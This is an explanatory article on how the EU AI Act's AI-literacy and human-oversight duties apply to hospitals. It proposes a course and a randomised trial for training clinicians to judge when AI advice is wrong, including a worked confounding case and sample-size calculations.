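Article 4 has applied since February 2025, but the EU weakened it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new versions together. Organisations previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

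The duty still applies. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by another law firm, A&O Shearman, describes it as an obligation of means, so a hospital must make an effort but doesn't have to achieve a particular result. Suppose a hospital sends 200 staff on a short course and half of them fail the final test. Under the old wording, an inspector could have asked whether the staff's AI literacy was sufficient and whether the hospital had done its best. Under the new wording, the hospital has probably complied, and it didn't have to set the test. It must still take account of what its staff already know and where they will use the AI, so showing radiologists and receptionists the same video might not be enough.

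The EU's stated reason is that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. That is reasonable for a small firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails, but less reassuring for a hospital. However, a hospital with high-risk systems will also have to meet Article 26.

The Act also defines AI literacy broadly, as the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A doctor could have all of that and still be unable to judge whether a recommendation is right for her patient. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives. The Omnibus mentions two competence frameworks as possible guides, but they are for ordinary citizens and schoolchildren.

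### Awareness of bias and competence to oversee

Article 14 is more specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly.

Reviewers must also be able to disregard the output and stop the system, according to *Art. 14 Human Oversight*, a summary on the compliance website myctrl.tools.

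Awareness of automation bias is probably the least useful item on the list. A provider could try to meet this requirement with an on-screen warning, but the Berlin students who had been warned still missed faults, and doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice even after 20 hours of AI literacy training.

Correct interpretation is a more demanding requirement. A doctor who thinks a third of sepsis alerts are true, when only an eighth are, has misinterpreted them, so interpreting a risk score correctly takes some skill with probability. Understanding a system's limitations could likewise include knowing that past treatment distorted its training data. But Article 14 mentions neither probability nor causal reasoning, and a provider could read both requirements much more narrowly.

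The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A hospital must therefore find competent people to oversee a high-risk system, even though it need not guarantee any level of AI literacy among its staff. The Omnibus left both this requirement and Article 14 unchanged.

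### When the high-risk duties begin

The Omnibus postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. Suppose a manufacturer first sells a diagnostic tool in March 2028, and a private hospital buys the same model in 2029. Because the first unit reached the market before August 2028, the high-risk duties will not apply unless the manufacturer significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may include those used in many public hospitals. Until then, a radiologist could use a newer tool and an older one on the same day, and the law would require her to be competent to oversee only the newer one.

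The Act's treatment of medical devices is also unsettled. The Commission proposed taking them out of the Act's full scope, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that the Council and the Parliament refused.

The first is in the Omnibus, which requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection. The Commission can then limit some of the Act's requirements for those products, including Article 14 but not Article 26. A manufacturer's duty to make oversight possible could therefore shrink while the hospital's duty to provide competent overseers stayed the same.

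The second is a separate revision of the medical device laws. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, written before the Omnibus became law, expects the EU to settle how the Act and the device laws fit together mainly through that revision. According to *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, the Commission's proposal would keep medical devices within the Act but no longer require them to meet its high-risk requirements. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to such products, and Article 26 isn't one of them.

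### What a hospital would have to show

If the high-risk duties are in force, a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in the brain on head scans could use its duties in Article 26 to work out what evidence to prepare for an inspector. The Act does not list the evidence an inspector would want.

| Duty | Evidence the hospital could offer | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the manufacturer's instructions | A protocol stating which patients and scans the tool covers | How to handle patients the instructions don't mention |
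| Assign competent, trained people | Names, qualifications, training records and perhaps test results | What they must know, and whether anyone must test it |
| Give them authority | A written rule that a radiologist may reject the AI's output | Whether the rule is enough if she needs a supervisor's approval |
| Give them support | Protected time, and a senior colleague to consult | How much time is enough |
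| Monitor the tool, and suspend it if it may present a risk | Regular counts of missed bleeds and false alarms | How large a fall in accuracy is too large |
| Keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months | The stored logs | Whether they must include the radiologist's decision and the final diagnosis |

The hospital has to base its monitoring on the manufacturer's instructions, which may fill some of these gaps. The last gap matters most for measuring how well radiologists review the AI's advice, because a log that contains only the AI's outputs can't show how often they overrode it when it was right and when it was wrong. Six months may also be too short for a cancer detector, since a missed cancer can take years to appear.

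It is also unclear who the overseer is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of scan to illustrate its framework. In that example, the radiologists who read the AI's flags are users, while the overseers are a senior radiologist who audits decisions and safety officers who watch for declining performance. But elsewhere the paper counts a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient as an overseer.

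A hospital with 40 radiologists might therefore train one senior radiologist thoroughly and give the other 39 only a short AI literacy course. An inspector might accept this, because Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff. But the arrangement would be poor if the senior radiologist audited scans a week later, after other doctors had treated the patients.

The hardest word to define is "effective", since Article 14 requires effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

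- People take over when the system fails or reaches its limits.
- People detect its errors and correct them.
- People and the AI together do better than either alone.

A radiology department could meet the first standard by reading scans unaided whenever the software crashed. The chest radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment would have failed the third, because seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. If a law doesn't specify which standard applies, a hospital can choose the easiest one.

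Guidance from the European Commission may settle some of this, though it would not bind the courts. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) describe guidelines on providers' and deployers' obligations as still to come.

### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from medical device regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this condition in guidance from January 2026. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption,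 so the bleed detector would still be regulated as a device, but a program that recommends a drug from a patient's written records might qualify.

The condition assumes that the professional has time to look at the basis of the recommendation, knows enough medicine to judge it, and understands evidence well enough to notice what is missing. A doctor can read in a few seconds that fewer patients died on the recommended drug than on the alternative, but she has not properly reviewed that claim until she has considered confounding.

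A developer can display such figures without knowing whether any doctor will question them. The safety of an exemption that rests on independent review is therefore limited by the reviewers' skill at questioning them. Vinas and colleagues' experiment with practising physicians suggests that a medical licence is weak evidence of this skill.

According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. In the United States, having a doctor who can review the output may help to keep software outside regulation, whereas EU regulation requires such a reviewer, among other things. The EU approach is safer in principle because an outside body also examines the device, but neither approach includes a measure of how well the doctor reviews the output.

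### What training frameworks add

Training frameworks could supply the detail that the law lacks. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) sets out four abilities: identifying ethical concerns about an AI project, matching them to standard ethical requirements, choosing measures to address them, and reasoning about conflicts between requirements. Participants practise these on realistic cases in a three-hour session, half of which is group work.

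The framework's "reviewer path" is for people who assess an AI system or project as a whole, mainly ethics experts, policy specialists, researchers from other fields and students. None of the four abilities is causal or probabilistic reasoning, and a doctor who had all four might still misread a risk score. The abilities would be more useful to a member of the hospital committee that decides whether to buy the system.

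The abilities go beyond awareness because participants have to propose measures and defend them, but this makes them hard to assess. Prégent and Grinbaum don't present their list of measures as correct answers, and they accept that matching a concern to a requirement depends partly on the evaluator's judgement. Examiners could mark how well a trainee justified her choices, but they might disagree with each other. A trainee's decision about whether a 12% risk justifies a bedside check is easier to mark once the hospital has set a threshold.

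*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) is a British white paper on clinicians' needs, mainly about how AI tools affect the people who use them. It was supported by the MPS Foundation, which funds patient safety research. In the foreword, the foundation says it wants clinicians to understand the opportunities and risks of AI and how to interact with it. This aim describes awareness but doesn't set a standard that a teacher could test.

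In the research behind the white paper, experienced NHS clinicians held mock consultations with actors about whether to start insulin or have a caesarean section. A simulated AI gave the clinicians varying amounts of information and direction. Clinicians and actors both worried about what would happen if the AI and the clinician disagreed, and all of them thought the clinician would be liable whatever happened. A court might decide otherwise, but a doctor who expects to be blamed may override the AI more or less often than the evidence justifies.

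### The case for leaving validation to institutions

Lawton and colleagues warn that companies that simply add a clinician as the final checkpoint risk turning her into a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for an AI's failures although other people's decisions, which she couldn't control, contributed to them. Gaube and colleagues make a similar point about oversight that gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. On this view, a course for reviewers could make matters worse, because a hospital could point to the certificate when something went wrong.

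Small sample sizes are another reason to leave validation to developers, regulators and hospital committees. Suppose a radiologist reads 160 head scans a month, of which 8 show bleeding, and the AI finds 90% of bleeds. On average, it will miss about 0.8 bleeds a month among her patients, or about 1.6 if a software update lowers its sensitivity to 80%. A month's scans are too few for her to tell those rates apart, even if she learns about every miss.

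A department with 20 such radiologists sees 160 bleeds a month, so the AI's misses rise from about 16 to about 32. If the AI had not declined, chance would seldom push the monthly count above 24. Someone who collected the whole department's results could therefore detect a decline within a month that no individual radiologist could see. She would have twenty times as much data as each radiologist, so she would not need to be better than them at reasoning about probability.

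This argument is correct about error rates, calibration and changes over time. It is also correct about most questions about how a model learned from past patients, because a doctor has no time during a shift to find the documents that answer them.

### What only the reviewer can see

But a committee that knows an AI misses 10% of bleeds still doesn't know which patients have the missed bleeds. To identify them, someone has to combine the AI's output with what is unusual about each patient.

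Suppose the AI also clears 95% of scans that show no bleeding. If 5% of all patients have a bleed, a "clear" result leaves a risk of about 0.6%. But a doctor might put the chance of a bleed at 50% before the scan for a patient on blood thinners who has hit his head and is becoming drowsy. If the AI performs equally well on such patients, a "clear" result still leaves him with a risk of almost 10%. The hospital can supply the AI's sensitivity and specificity, but the 50% estimate has to come from someone who knows about the drowsiness.

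Institutions also depend on reviewers for information. A hospital must report a serious incident immediately, and the Act's definition includes a death that an AI malfunction indirectly led to. The hospital can report such a death only if someone connects it with the AI. If the software marks a scan as clear and a radiologist finds a bleed in time, there may be no incident to report, but the near miss is still useful evidence about the tool.

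The institutional argument is therefore a good reason not to ask reviewers to validate an AI, and a poor reason not to train them. A sensible division of the checks would be:

| Check | Who should do it | What the reviewer needs or contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome and patients the model learned from, and how doctors had treated them | The developer documents it, and regulators and the hospital committee examine it | A short summary, including the known weaknesses |
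| Accuracy and calibration among local patients | The hospital, before and after it introduces the tool | The figures for patients like hers |
| The threshold for an alert, and the action that should follow | The committee, with the clinicians who will respond | Her view of what a false alarm costs |
| Changes in performance, including after updates | The developer and the hospital's safety staff | Reports of errors and near misses |
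| Whether the AI's input is correct for this patient | The reviewer | Access to the scan or record |
| Whether she knows something the AI does not | The reviewer | A list of the AI's inputs |
| Whether following the advice would take away care that this patient needs | The reviewer | Her knowledge of the patient, and authority to override |

The causal questions from the pneumonia case and the uncertainty questions from the sepsis case fall on both sides of this division. A radiologist doesn't have to check whether a tool is well calibrated, but she should know that somebody must, recognise when nobody has, and be able to use the result. If the hospital can't give her the figures, she should say so, and the committee should consider whether the tool is ready for use.

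## How a course could be built and tested

A hospital that leaves validation to a committee still has to train its reviewers for their own work. The table lists eight competencies and the error each should prevent. The last column shows whether researchers have tested each skill on AI advice, on other tasks, or not at all.

| Competency | Error it should prevent | Exercise | Test item | Evidence |
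|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn an alert into counts | Mistaking the share of cases caught for the share of alerts that are true | Fill in a table for 1,000 local patients | A tool flags 12 of 20 patients with sepsis and 98 of 980 without it. What share of alerts is true? (11%) | Tested on other tasks (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer) |
| Ask who got a treatment, and why | Crediting the treatment with a difference between patients | Work through a case like the one below | Patients on a drug died less often. Give a reason other than the drug | Tested on other tasks (Chesire and colleagues) |
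| Ask what care a risk score assumes | Withholding the care that keeps the risk low | Discuss the pneumonia model and asthma | Does this low score justify sending the patient home? | Untested |
| Separate new evidence from evidence the AI has used | Counting the same shadow twice | List reasons for a view and cross out those the AI shares | You and the AI reacted to one shadow. How far should its flag move you? | Untested |
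| Give calibrated probabilities | Overconfidence | Estimate 50 archived cases and see the Brier score | Estimate 50 new cases | Tested on other tasks (Mellers and colleagues) |
| Judge the case before seeing the advice | Copying misleading advice | Record an answer, then open the advice | Cases with right and wrong advice, scored separately | Tested on AI advice (Yan) |
| Know how the local tool fails | Trusting its silence or its wrong labels | Practise on its past misses and past wrong labels | New cases of both kinds | Tested on other tasks (Bahner and colleagues) |
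| Do the work without AI | Deskilling | Regular sessions without AI, with feedback | New cases with the AI off | Untested |

Only one row of the table has evidence from AI advice, and that evidence is indirect. Yan's trainee teachers judged before seeing the AI's advice because the experiment required it, so the result doesn't show that people will do so unprompted after a lesson. A list of the AI's inputs did not stop the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study from counting evidence twice, so the exercise on shared evidence may need more than such a list.

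Expert agreement that a skill matters can't fill these gaps. In *What and when*, a 2026 study, panels of students, teachers and outside experts agreed on AI competencies for medical students. The paper acknowledges that it does not show that acquiring these competencies improves clinical reasoning or patient safety.

### What every reviewer needs and what a specialist needs

Anyone who acts on AI advice needs all eight competencies at a basic level. Each department also needs one or two specialists who can read a validation study, check calibration in different patient groups, help choose thresholds and keep a bank of teaching cases. Specialists should also be able to decide which variables to adjust for in an analysis, a task the Leeds students found very hard.

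*A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* proposes a similar arrangement, with a shared core for all doctors and different cases and materials for each specialty. In *Advancing AI Competency in Graduate Medical Education*, Mahmud, Jadotte and Lane expect doctors to have different roles with AI but want all of them to be able to evaluate it critically.

Reviewers also need to know which checks are not their job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards they asked to be told clearly what they were responsible for and to learn more about what the AI could do. A course could start by explaining both.

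### The order of the lessons

The following sequence would take about eight hours before a reviewer starts using the tool, plus short sessions later.

1. Probability as counts (one hour). Reviewers turn the local tool's alerts into tables of patients.
2. Causal questions (two hours). They ask who received a treatment, who is missing from the data and what care a score assumes.
3. The local tool's known failures (one hour). They study real examples of what it missed and what it got wrong.
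4. Mixed cases (four hours, in two sessions). They record their own judgement, see advice that may be right or wrong, and decide.
5. Feedback on outcomes (monthly, once they are using the tool). They see how their own estimates and overrides turned out.
6. Refreshers (an hour every six months, and after any major update).

The course starts with counts because they are quick to learn and the later lessons use them. A reviewer can't make sense of "the tool misses 10% of bleeds" until she can work out how many of her patients would have a missed bleed.

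The causal lesson comes before reviewers see the tool's failures, so that they can understand why it fails. A reviewer who understands why a model underestimates the risk to asthma patients, rather than just memorising that it does, may suspect the same problem with another disease.

The lesson on failures should cover omissions as well as visible mistakes. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, and *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites research in which their most common error was leaving something out. To notice a missing symptom, a doctor has to remember the conversation, because reading the draft more carefully won't reveal it. The mixed cases should also include some errors the lesson didn't mention, or reviewers may learn to look only for the ones it covered.

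Raka and colleagues recommend a similar progression for trainees who edit AI notes. Trainees start with factual errors that they can check against a known answer, then move to notes that are accurate but emphasize the wrong things, and finish by deciding how far to rely on the AI in different situations. After each exercise in this last stage, trainees rate how thorough their review was and compare that rating with the number of errors they caught. Adding this comparison to the mixed cases would be useful, though nobody has yet tested the framework.

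Hospitals are more likely to skip refreshers than any other part of the course. *AI-PACE*, a review of 23 articles on teaching doctors about AI, found that existing teaching tended to be short-term and to lack reinforcement.

### One case from start to finish

In this invented case, a 71-year-old man has a serious lung infection, and his oxygen level has been falling for three hours. The hospital treats such infections with drug A or drug B. Its guideline, based on a randomised trial, recommends drug A over drug B when oxygen is falling. The reviewer records drug A as her choice and says she is 70% sure.

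She then opens the AI's advice. It recommends drug B with 99% confidence because, in its records of 1,000 past patients on each drug, 8% of those on drug B died, compared with 13% of those on drug A.

She starts by turning the percentages into counts, 80 deaths on drug B and 130 on drug A. Next, she asks what the 99% refers to. With this many patients, chance would very rarely produce so large a gap, so there is good reason to be confident that patients on drug B died less often. But that is a claim about the records, and the doctor wants to know what each drug would do for this man. Ten times as many similar records would increase the AI's confidence without correcting its error.

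Her third step is to ask who got each drug. She knows that doctors on her ward reserve drug A for patients whose oxygen is falling. The tool's inputs include oxygen at admission but not how it changed afterwards. Falling oxygen makes a patient more likely to get drug A and more likely to die, so drug A looks worse than it is.

This flaw weakens the argument for drug B but doesn't prove that drug A is better. If she had no other evidence, she would have to ask the pharmacist or a senior colleague. Here the trial behind the guideline supports drug A, so she overrides the AI and writes a one-sentence reason: "Sicker patients get drug A, and the AI can't identify them."

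The teacher then shows her the figures that were missing from the screen.

| | Deaths on drug A | Deaths on drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen falling | 120 of 800 (15%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Oxygen stable | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| All patients | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

Among patients like this man, fewer died on drug A. Drug B looked better overall only because most patients who got it were less ill.

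A later exercise should present almost the same case with the opposite answer. The AI again recommends drug B with 99% confidence, but now its figures come from a new, larger trial that randomly assigned the drugs to patients with falling oxygen. A reviewer who has only learned to object to every comparison as confounded will override good advice, and should lose marks for it.

### Supervising trainees with DEFT-AI

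Trainees also use AI between lessons, often while treating patients. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) proposes a method, DEFT-AI, for the senior doctors who supervise these trainees. DEFT stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching, and the method ends with a recommendation about AI use.

Suppose a trainee tells her supervisor that she plans to give the man drug B because the AI was 99% confident. The conversation could go like this:

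1. Diagnosis. The supervisor asks the trainee to explain her own reasoning aloud, then to describe which AI tool she used and what she asked it. The supervisor can now tell which ideas were the trainee's own.
2. Evidence. The supervisor asks what supports drug B, what counts against it and how she checked the AI's answer. Hill, in *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a teaching handout, also suggests asking whether she read the sources the AI cited.
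3. Feedback. The trainee considers where her reasoning differed from the AI's, which of them was right and what she needs to learn.
4. Teaching. The supervisor fills the gap, in this case by explaining why drug A's patients were sicker.
5. Recommendation. They agree whether she should keep using AI for such decisions and how closely someone should supervise her. Chang and Day (2025), in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, end their version with these questions.

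The method costs little and needs no new software. It also gives trainees practice with real patients in several of the skills in the competency table. However, the evidence for it is indirect, because the original paper is a review article and none of the guides described here reports a trial of the method. *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*, a teaching resource from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), presents the method as a way to prevent deskilling, but this effect has not yet been shown.

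The best support for DEFT-AI comes from trials of an older teaching method, the One-Minute Preceptor, which is a short sequence of questions that many clinical teachers already use. Hill calls DEFT-AI "The One-Minute Preceptor for the AI Era". According to *Increasing the quantity and quality of searching for current best evidence*, a 2014 trial protocol, randomised trials have consistently found the older method effective. Those trials make it plausible that structured questioning helps trainees learn, but they didn't test whether it helps them catch an AI's mistakes.

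Teaching trainees to ask the AI to explain its reasoning may do harm, though it is common advice and appears in AAAAI's *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), a handout from an American society of allergy specialists. Teng and colleagues found that misleading AI explanations lowered medical students' accuracy, so a trainee who asks for an explanation may become more attached to a wrong answer. It would be safer to have her look for the evidence somewhere else.

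*When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) proposes an alternative called SEED (surface, explore, evaluate, decide). Its questions are closer to the causal ones, since they cover which inputs the AI uses, what it assumes about the patient and what it leaves out. But SEED begins when the trainee and the AI disagree, so it doesn't apply when the trainee has simply adopted the AI's answer. A supervisor could begin with DEFT-AI and use Heslin's questions for the evidence step. Nobody has tested SEED either.

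### The missing trial

None of the trials covered so far taught reviewers causal and probabilistic reasoning and then compared them with an untrained group on a mixture of right and wrong AI advice. Qazi and colleagues tested an interface aid, but all the doctors in their trial had already taken an AI literacy course. A better trial would randomly assign practising doctors to training, an interface aid, both or neither.

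Testing training and the aid together would help a hospital decide whether to pay for training. Once a hospital has installed the aid, giving it to another user costs little, so training would have to improve on the aid alone to be worth the staff time. The aid might also help only people who know how to use it.

A good candidate for the aid is software that hides the advice until the reviewer has recorded her own answer. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, such as this, among the measures that have improved reliance on AI, whereas showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect. The researchers would have to measure unaided skill on separate cases, because asking everyone to answer before seeing the advice would give the aid to all four groups.

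The main test could have 30 short cases, at about four minutes each, with wrong advice in six. Two of the six errors would be causal, two would involve probability, and two would be ordinary clinical mistakes that the course didn't cover. If trained doctors also rejected more of these ordinary mistakes, the course may have made them more careful or more suspicious in general. The 24 cases with correct advice would show which it was, because suspicious doctors would reject more of that advice too.

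Researchers testing the course should separately report the share of the AI's wrong advice that doctors reject and the share of its right advice that they reject. They should also check whether doctors who reject wrong advice replace it with a right answer. Doctors in the comparison group would take a course of the same length on another subject, so that extra attention from the researchers couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

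All four groups would take the test again after six months, with new cases. They would also work through ten cases without AI before the course, just after it and at six months. If the doctors use AI at work in the meantime, the ten cases would show whether those with training keep more of their unaided skill. Finding out whether AI had caused any loss of skill would require another group that worked without AI throughout.

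### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose doctors who haven't taken the course reject 40% of wrong advice, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60%. The 40% is plausible for fairly experienced doctors because it falls between the scores of the moderately and very experienced radiologists who saw wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, the number of independent judgements in each group is:

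*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

The 0.5 is the average of 40% and 60%, while 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and chance of detection.

Six judgements by one doctor are not independent, because a doctor who rejects one piece of wrong advice is more likely to reject the next. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. At 0, the six judgements are as informative as judgements from six different doctors, and at 1, they are no more informative than a single judgement. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, in which *m* is the number of judgements per doctor:

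design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

If each doctor reviews six faulty cases and the ICC is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. Each group then needs 97 × 2 = 194 judgements. At six judgements per doctor, that takes 33 doctors per group, or 132 for four groups.

The 0.2 is an assumption, and the choice of value makes a large difference. *Patient factors associated with conveyance decision-making by Emergency Medical Services professionals*, a study in which ambulance staff judged written cases, used the same figure. *Using a theory-based, customized video game as an educational tool*, a protocol for a trial of training in trauma decisions, assumed 0.45 based on earlier data.

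| ICC | Design effect | Doctors per group | Doctors in four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 33 | 132 |
| 0.45 | 3.25 | 53 | 212 |

The researchers could estimate the ICC in a small pilot before they choose a sample size. They should also allow for dropouts. If a quarter of the doctors miss the six-month test, the trial has to start with 176 to finish with 132.

These numbers are enough to compare training alone with neither training nor aid. Testing whether training works better with the aid than without it would take more people, because the researchers would have to compare two differences. They would need about 250 doctors to detect a 20-point gap between those differences at an ICC of 0.2.

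The effect of training is harder to measure precisely when the advice is right. A group of 33 doctors, each judging 24 cases with right advice, would make 792 judgements. Because judgements by the same doctor tend to be similar, the design effect is 5.6, and the 792 judgements are equivalent to only about 141 independent ones. If doctors with and without training both rejected 5% of right advice, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 5 percentage points either way.

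That is too wide to show whether training improves decisions overall. If an AI answers yes/no questions correctly 90% of the time, rejecting 20 percentage points more of its wrong advice raises doctors' accuracy by 2 points, but rejecting 2.2 points more of its correct advice would cancel that gain. The trial could show convincingly that training helps doctors catch errors and still leave open whether it makes them more accurate in everyday work. To find out, researchers would need several hundred doctors in each group, or a long follow-up of overrides in real use.

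Doctors in the same department may also pass on what they learned to colleagues. Assigning whole departments to training would reduce this, but the trial would need more people because colleagues tend to resemble each other. *Sample size determination across study designs* gives a typical intraclass correlation, a measure of this resemblance, of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching sites. At 0.05, with 20 people per site, the required number nearly doubles. Assigning individual doctors and asking them not to share the material would require fewer people but would be less reliable at preventing sharing.

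### Staff time and the shelf life of a course

An eight-hour course for 200 hospital reviewers would take 1,600 hours of staff time, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. Two refreshers a year would add 400 hours. The hospital would also have to pay specialists to prepare cases and someone to follow up outcomes. The course would still be less than half as long as the one in the first two Pakistani trials.

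Some AI tools could free up the time needed for training. Raka and colleagues cite an evaluation in which AI scribes saved resident doctors 94 minutes per eight hours of scheduled work. At that rate, a resident would recover the time spent on an eight-hour course in just over five working days. A sepsis alert system may save no time, in which case training staff to review its alerts would have to come out of hours they would otherwise spend on patients.

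A hospital that can't afford the full course should probably keep the mixed cases and the lesson on counts, and set up its software so that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. The causal lesson is harder to rank because it addresses the errors reviewers are least likely to notice on the screen, but nobody has shown that it changes how they use AI advice.

The lessons on counts and causes should last for years because they don't depend on a particular model, but the list of the tool's failures, its error rates and its thresholds can all become outdated with the next update. In the earlier example of bedside X-rays, a radiologist who was right on 75% of them did better by reading them herself. If an update raises the AI's accuracy on them to 90% and nobody tells her, she will get 15 fewer right in every 100 by still relying on her own reading than she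 would by following the AI. Raka and colleagues expect that as models improve in this way, teachers will have to worry less about excessive trust and more about reflexive distrust.

A hospital can help keep the course current by marking every tool-specific fact in it with the model's version and a review date. When the developer releases an update, the department's specialist can run the bank of old cases through the new version before anyone uses it. She can then remove from the course any failures the new version no longer makes, add new ones and send reviewers a short set of new cases.

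Model updates are also a problem, because with a six-month retest, the model that supplied the advice may be obsolete before the results appear. The researchers could settle the advice in advance and choose errors that aren't specific to one model, such as mistaking a difference between patients for an effect of treatment. Even then, a newer model may make such errors less often and justify them more persuasively, so the hospital would need to repeat at least the part of the test that uses wrong advice.
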